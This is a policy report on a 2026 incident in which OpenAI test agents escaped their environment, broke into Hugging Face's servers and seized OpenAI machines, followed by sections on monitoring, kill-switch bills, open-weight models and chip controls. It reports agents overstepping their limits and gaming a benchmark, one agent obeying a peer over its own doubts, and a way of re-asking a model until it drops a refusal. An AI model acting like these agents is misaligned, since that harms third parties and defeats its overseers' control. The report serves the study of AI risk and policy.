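| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
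| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI system |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents have been doing |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full account |

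Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents had also taken full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

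The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the right answer to their task, but they had read that the test also checked how a model found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. A few agents recognised that they were attacking a real company and refused to take part. Another had doubts but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to.

The public first heard of the accident from Hugging Face, the victim, much as it had learned of Castle Bravo's fallout from the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*. OpenAI might have disclosed it anyway. Kahn and Forlini note that the company had just described other escapes by the same unreleased model, though none of those had reached another company's systems (*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026).

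OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and argued that existing tools could have prevented it. It had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

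### A Chinese model in the defence

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models available only through their developers' services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept attack data and stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The analysis took hours instead of days.

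Hugging Face wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they could run themselves and to check it before they needed it. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it.

The case for open models looked stronger after OpenAI came forward, because closed models had carried out the attack and an open one had helped to investigate it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. According to Ofonagoro's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, nearly 200 American startups were also urging Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models. They argued on grounds of cost and competition, and Hugging Face's experience added a security argument.

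But the accident also supports the opposite case. These closed models were dangerous partly because OpenAI had turned down their safeguards for a test, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model of the same ability. OpenAI expects open-weight models that capable soon. After the attack, it deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, which nobody could have done if the weights had been public.

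A narrower solution to Hugging Face's problem with safeguards is to give trusted defenders access to closed models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. These programmes help only defenders who join before they are attacked, and members must still send sensitive data to another company.

### OpenAI pauses and its rivals continue

OpenAI made the largest changes. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow the model's development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning,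 in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI gave the accident and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for its stricter controls, so it might have introduced some of them even if its agents had never reached Hugging Face.

Under the new rules, OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute overhead at 20%.

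These measures did not prevent another escape. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. NORAD's new rules after the false alarm of 1979 had similarly failed to prevent another false alarm.

OpenAI described further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The company's most advanced training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a written argument, backed by evidence, that its work is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff or the public.

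OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is the clearest example of caution keeping a model from the public, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon after, in November.

Anthropic did not join the August pause. Days earlier, it had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed cases of their own models reaching real organisations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that there was no guarantee that either OpenAI or Anthropic would give itself enough time before moving on. Helen Toner,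 a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful and thought the pause could be a model for later ones, in which companies take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

In the earlier race models, a side that expects its rival to carry on usually has little reason to stop. OpenAI still stopped, but only partly and for a few weeks. One reason may be that the accident, unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, also harmed the technology's owner. The agents had taken over some of OpenAI's own computers.

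By September the companies were asking for rules that would also bind their rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. These requests may reflect real alarm, but they also serve the companies' interests, because OpenAI can bear a 20% increase in computing costs more easily than a new competitor can.

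### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the gap in the law that had led the Commerce Department to use export rules against Anthropic in June.

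The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was drafted before the accident became public, and the accident then brought its sponsors attention. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to shut the system down or cut off users, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Serious incidents include those that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and those in which a system hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and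 a company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The Act probably would not have covered the accident its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. One could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part in the attack, and that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A court might accept these arguments, but a law written in response to the accident would have covered it without them.

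The bill would do even less about open-weight models. It covers companies that provide a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights might not be covered. Even if it were, no switch could shut down the copies other people had downloaded. The bill mentions how a developer releases its weights only as one factor for the department to consider when it updates the definitions of who and what the law covers.

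A kill switch could also encourage other countries to build their own models or run open-weight ones, which Washington cannot turn off. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments were already uneasy about American control over the models they used. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

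#### What happened to it in Congress

In late November the Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who had just won a senior post in the incoming Democratic majority, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

On 16 September Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. The bill would have required a shutdown mechanism but let companies decide when to use it. Paul objected that such a broad requirement might cover search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the danger, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

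Bill Gates objected to the idea of a kill switch. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that he said models could not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. OpenAI's agents had in fact taken over computers, but OpenAI and Hugging Face managed to stop them. The accident supports his preference for monitoring, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but took eight days after the break-in to notice what they were doing.

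The week of Kennedy's attempt, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, explained why Congress was not acting: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, and most of his colleagues evidently did not see it as such a moment.

### The White House and the voters

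President Trump's position shifted during the autumn, but not towards binding limits. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI risks, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

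The condition about China reflects the same fear of a rival that the counter-argument is based on. Trump came to accept that AI was risky, but not that the United States should give up any of its lead.

Voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November. In a poll by the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, 81% of voters said they wanted candidates who supported AI safety. Polls like this don't measure whether an issue decides people's votes. An analysis in the publication Transformer found that AI did not seem to have decided many races outside some local contests and ballot measures. Candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, however, while those backed by safety groups did well, and the analysis concluded that strong legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's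 agenda.

Any new law will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

It is hard to know how much of this shift the accident caused. Claude Mythos had already alarmed officials in the spring. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill everyone, and in November a series of computer outages disrupted air travel and banking. Officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them, but they added to public worry about AI. Voters also had complaints unrelated to rogue models, such as job losses and electricity bills.

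### Limits on care and limits on access

The proposals and measures that followed the accident mostly concern how carefully companies handle powerful models.

| Response | Latest position | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Over by 1 October | OpenAI's own training, for a few weeks |
| OpenAI's new rules | In force | How OpenAI trains, tests and releases models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee, late November | How large providers run their models |
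| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked, 16 September | How developers design their models |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; revision under way in November | What developers must disclose and have audited |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | No date for a vote, mid-September | Whether anyone may build superintelligence |

Only the Sanders bill would limit who may build a dangerous model, by banning everyone from building one. None of these measures would stop a particular country, company or group from obtaining a model that already exists. The June directive against Anthropic had tried to, but the government withdrew it before the break-in.

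Rules requiring developers to take care can still slow the spread of a dangerous ability. If a developer shelves a model, nobody else can use or distil it. Expensive safety requirements would also reduce the number of companies able to compete. But such a law in the United States would mainly bind companies that do business there, and would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model.

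The political response may also be far from over. 5 December is only 21 weeks after the break-in. After Castle Bravo, the nuclear powers took more than four years to suspend testing and more than nine to sign a treaty. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, a much greater shock, they took over nine months to agree on the test ban. By that standard, expecting a law by December would be unreasonable, especially in an election year. The Congress that voters chose in November does not meet until January 2027.

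Governments have less time to respond to AI than they had to respond to nuclear weapons in the 1950s. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would have doubled between the break-in and early December. If Congress took as long to act as negotiators took to agree on the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, it would be regulating models that could complete hacking tasks four times as long as those the models that attacked Hugging Face could complete.

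## Kimi K3 and the spread of open-weight models

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model, Kimi K3, on Hugging Face's website for anyone to download. Moonshot can never lock Kimi K3 away, as OpenAI could with the model mainly responsible for the break-in, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share them.

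### Why nobody can recall published weights

Every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重* (2026), so it fits on one portable hard drive.

A country that buys a reactor usually keeps needing fuel and parts from abroad, so a supplier that regrets the sale can still apply pressure. Someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. Downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would keep working even if Moonshot went bankrupt or the Chinese government shut the company down.

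Publishing the weights also stops the developer from monitoring use, applying filters and banning users, because the model no longer runs only on the developer's computers. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which users can often remove by fine-tuning. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that testers did not need to fine-tune V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When it refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times until it agreed.

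The main practical limit is hardware. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). But people can rent computing power by the hour, and models need less hardware over time to reach a given level of ability. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier.

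### How far open models trail

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by looking for older closed models that performed about as well as new open ones. It tested V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in.

One set of tests had 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, such as breaking a code or working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with no security training to those suited to a professional with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

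AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including one with the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos was the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking in its time. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

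The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

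#### The test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a working exploit, K3 scored 32.2%. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 achieved no full takeovers on the 41 tasks, while the American models averaged 20.

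CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 did slightly better than the 16 steps AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model from February, which would put K3 about five months behind on this test. K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before April.

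The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The comparison therefore understates how useful K3 is to a member of the public who wants to break into a computer, because a weaker model that agrees to help can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

#### Why the estimates differ

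By autumn, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the model was the best open-weight model at hacking in October and performed as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
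| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Part of the difference is that open models have been closer to the leading models in general ability than in hacking. The choice of test also matters, since AISI found a longer lag on its simulated networks than on its short tasks.

The estimated lag can also change because the best closed models improve unevenly. In a hypothetical example, closed models gain one point a month until they reach 10 in March, then jump to 16 in April. Open models have 6 points in March and also gain one a month. They reach 10 in July, four months after closed models did. In October they reach 13, a level closed models passed in April, so the lag is now six months even though open models are still improving at the same rate. They reach 16 the following January, nine months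 after closed models did.

Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 were a jump of this kind in April 2026. AISI's July study matched the open models with closed models from before the jump, and AISI warned that its results were not a forecast of when open models would catch up with Mythos. The longer lag that Epoch AI found in October may partly reflect the jump, so it is weak evidence that open developers are falling behind.

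### What a lag means for danger

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. At the pace of progress AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete hacking tasks roughly two to three times as long as those the best open models can complete.

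But a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, as Epoch AI showed in October with an attack on Firefox. The browser's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

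A constant lag also protects less each year, because open models keep gaining dangerous abilities. Whether someone can use those abilities depends on their own skill and resources as well as the model. Webster points out that Anthropic found the security flaws by combining Mythos with skilled security researchers and enormous computing power. He leaves open whether there are attackers who have the skill and resources and lack only a better model. The Firefox exploits suggest that $1,000 is sometimes enough, though Epoch AI's researchers were also skilled. None of these tests measured help with biological weapons, where the lag could be quite different.

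### The alarm in Washington

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests, but not Claude Fable 5. Within a day, K3 had overtaken Fable 5 in a widely followed ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites, a first for a Chinese model.

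So many people signed up for Kimi K3 that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers within days. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights* that the company released the weights as promised. The shortage helps explain why a company would give away its most valuable product. Other firms can run K3 on their own hardware, which spreads the model further than Moonshot could alone, while Moonshot keeps selling access through its own service and asks outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

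By then the American government was threatening to punish Moonshot. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable to develop K3 and of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with the foreign companies on it. An official told Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that talks about the blacklist were only preliminary.

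The officials objected to covert distillation, not to open weights as such. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios praised open models and ordinary distillation in the same statement, and condemned only "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". In November the Commerce Department tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced computing abroad but did not restrict published weights.

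#### Did Moonshot copy Claude Fable?

Distilling a closed model on a large scale takes millions of requests, which a developer can spread over many accounts. In February Anthropic said the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which makes each account look more like an ordinary customer's.

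The charge about Fable is hard to assess because Kratsios said only that the government had "information". The June shutdown left Moonshot less than three weeks in total to use the public version of Fable 5 before it unveiled K3. That might have been long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but it cannot explain most of what K3 can do. Earlier distillation from other Claude models could have contributed more.

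The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce, in its first formal response, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

K3's uneven results are compatible with some copying. The State Department warned in an April cable that distilled models could look comparable to the original on selected tests without matching its full performance. K3 led a ranking for building websites, but at building exploits it scored less than half as high as the leading American models. Fable's safeguards would have blocked many of the hacking answers that Moonshot would have needed to copy that skill. But it is just as possible that Moonshot distilled nothing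 from Fable and simply spent less effort on hacking.

Whatever happened in this case, distillation weakens the protection of keeping weights secret, because a developer can copy part of a closed model's ability and publish the resulting model. Amodei argues that distillation cannot produce a model equal to the original but can bring Chinese models within a few months of it. If he is right, preventing distillation would make those models lag further behind but would not stop the spread of capable open-weight models.

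### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

The letter, hosted online as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that restricting them would be worse, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them would leave the whole economy exposed if one failed. The companies also wanted targeted action against unlawful copying through distillation,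 but no broad limits on the technique.

Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called harmless ones a public good. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. He thought such a ban would protect firms like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, since it would cover legitimate American businesses and rarely apply to criminals or terrorists.

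He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Both sides had money at stake, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those accusing Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. But Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power.

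#### Who gains from open weights

Open-weight models can help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. They also help researchers. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research because certain experiments require access to the numbers inside a model.

Countries without leading AI laboratories may gain the most from open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme and the city government of Rio de Janeiro have each built a model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Such countries can adapt an open-weight model to local needs and keep their data at home, and no foreign government can switch it off. The June directive against Anthropic made this last advantage obvious. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the timing as deliberate. Z.ai must already have been close to finishing the model, so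 the directive helped the company advertise it more than develop it.

A government that has its own copy of an open-weight model may still rely on Chinese companies for the systems around it. Another Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised telephone networks that Chinese companies built in poorer countries, which customers later found hard to replace. The government is still in a stronger position than the customer of a closed model, because a supplier can cut off all access to a closed model at once but cannot take back a copy of an open one. This also means that nobody can take a dangerous open-weight model away from a terrorist who has a copy.

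Amodei's best argument is that nobody has shown that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects biology to favour attackers strongly, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Defenders are better placed in software because they can patch it, but the Firefox exploits show that attackers can sometimes act before a patch reaches users.

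Amodei's proposed pre-release tests would have to measure what an open model can do once someone has removed its refusals. A developer can make removing refusals less useful by leaving dangerous information out of the training data, though users could try to teach the model that information later. Amodei recognises that the tests would need to be global and that China would have to agree. He thinks it might agree on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

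### China's second thoughts

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese policy matters more to their spread than US policy. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open-source AI, but in the same speech he asked for better safeguards against losing control of AI.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States. When companies publish weights, developers elsewhere improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to run them. Customers who might not trust a Chinese online service also trust open models more. A product director at Z.ai said American customers "just don't accept your API",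 meaning a service that runs on the company's own computers.

Security concerns have not yet outweighed these benefits. Webster suggests that Chinese officials may feel safe following about six months behind the United States, because they expect American companies to encounter any new danger first. The officials could then block the next Chinese release. This strategy depends on American developers recognising the danger and disclosing it in time, but OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents had broken into another company.

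After Claude Mythos was announced, its hacking ability worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. This is the most direct evidence so far that Anthropic's warning encouraged rivals, although those companies would have pursued better models in any case. Beijing's worry also seems to have given it a reason to control AI exports.

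#### The draft controls

In early July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release.

The draft that the ministry published on 16 October was milder. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. It would ban some exports outright, such as the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The rules would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so Kimi K3 and every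 other published model would be exempt.

The rules' effect on unpublished models is less clear. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that publishing a new model containing restricted technology might require a licence. If so, Beijing could refuse a licence for a model it considered too dangerous. In October CNAS described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

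#### What Chinese developers are doing

Some companies have already kept their best models closed for commercial reasons. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April that Alibaba was offering new Qwen models only through its own service and Z.ai was doing the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Training had become too expensive for them to give every model away. ByteDance also keeps its main Doubao models closed.

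The trend did not last. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot published K3 in July, and Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts that Chinese companies will keep releasing both open and closed models. That seems likely as long as open models bring publicity and customers. But each company can reverse its policy with its next model, and a lab that pulls clearly ahead of its competitors would have less reason to share its weights.

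### What a ban could still reach

The United States has never had a law in force against publishing model weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

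A new ban could not remove the copies of K3 that people already have. Hugging Face could delete the model's page, but anyone with a copy could post it elsewhere. A ban on use would mostly affect businesses that obey the law, and would deny them a cheap model that their foreign competitors could still run.

Governments have more influence over the data centers where people run the largest models. Few users own enough hardware to run K3, so most will rent it or use a company that hosts the model. A law could require large hosting companies to identify customers, filter dangerous requests and report suspicious activity. This would restore some of the safeguards lost when a developer publishes weights, at least against casual misuse. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that had its own computers or had taken over someone else's.

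A ban could at most prevent the next release. An American law would achieve little by itself, because OpenAI and Google already reserve their most capable models for their own services and the leading open models come from China. China's position resembles that of France in the early 1970s, when French companies could sell nuclear plants that other suppliers wanted to withhold. The suppliers' restrictions worked better once France joined them. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI where they can discuss common limits, but there is no evidence that they have agreed on any.

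Even a temporary ban could be worthwhile in the case of hacking. A published model's weights do not improve by themselves, and defenders can use newer models to fix the flaws it can find. K3 should therefore be less dangerous to well-maintained software in two years than it is now, although users can keep it dangerous for longer by training it further or giving it better tools. Delaying the release of a model as capable as Mythos by six months would give defenders that much more time to make repairs.

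Delay helps less with biological weapons, because protecting people against a pathogen takes longer than updating a browser. The most valuable ban would therefore apply to the first open model that gives substantial help in making such a weapon. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose research has state funding, has proposed a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. The proposal is not law in China, and it would work only if it took effect before a developer published such a model.

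## The proposal to control AI chips as uranium is controlled

No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but training a new one takes thousands of specialised chips. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Some researchers therefore want governments to treat chips much as they treat uranium, by tracking who makes them, who buys them and what the owners do with them.

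*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the comparison in detail. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI. Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues consider computing power easier to govern because large data centres are hard to hide, a chip's owner can stop others from using it, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and a handful of companies dominate key stages of production.

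### Ore and enrichment, chips and training

| | Nuclear weapon | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Uranium ore | Silicon and other materials |
| Intermediate product | Yellowcake, a uranium concentrate | AI chips |
| Main process | Enrichment | Training |
| Result | Uranium enriched to a low or high level | A model of low or high ability |

In this comparison, a trained model corresponds to enriched uranium. Enrichment and training are both slow and expensive, and both can produce something useful or dangerous. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. But a state with highly enriched uranium still has to build the bomb, whereas someone with a dangerous model only has to run it.

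Chips are clearly easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because their production is more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues, while some stages of chip production depend on a single company. TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

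Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because chips process data and so are more like the centrifuges that process uranium than the uranium itself. A state that used a foreign enrichment plant would still have to ship the uranium home, but a company can train a model on rented chips abroad and download the result. Chips are also harder to detect at borders than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

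The largest difference is that there are "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights", as Sastry and colleagues admit. Published information about bombs rarely brings a state close to having one. Libya, for example, had drawings of a bomb but never produced the uranium it needed. Published weights are more like the enriched uranium than the drawings, because they let someone with moderate skill skip training, the stage that chip controls restrict.

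### Creating a model and using one

By a common approximation, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, while running it takes about two. Training therefore takes about as much computation as running the model on three times as much text. If a model trains on 40 trillion tokens and a long hacking task uses 100 million, one training run takes about as much computation as 1.2 million such tasks.

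Kimi K3 shows the same gap in hardware. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which could fit on 12 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Two standard servers with eight chips each would have enough memory left over to run the model for a few users at a time. Regulators have used 10<sup>26</sup> operations (100 trillion trillion) as a threshold for training advanced models. A training run of that size would take the same 16 chips several centuries.

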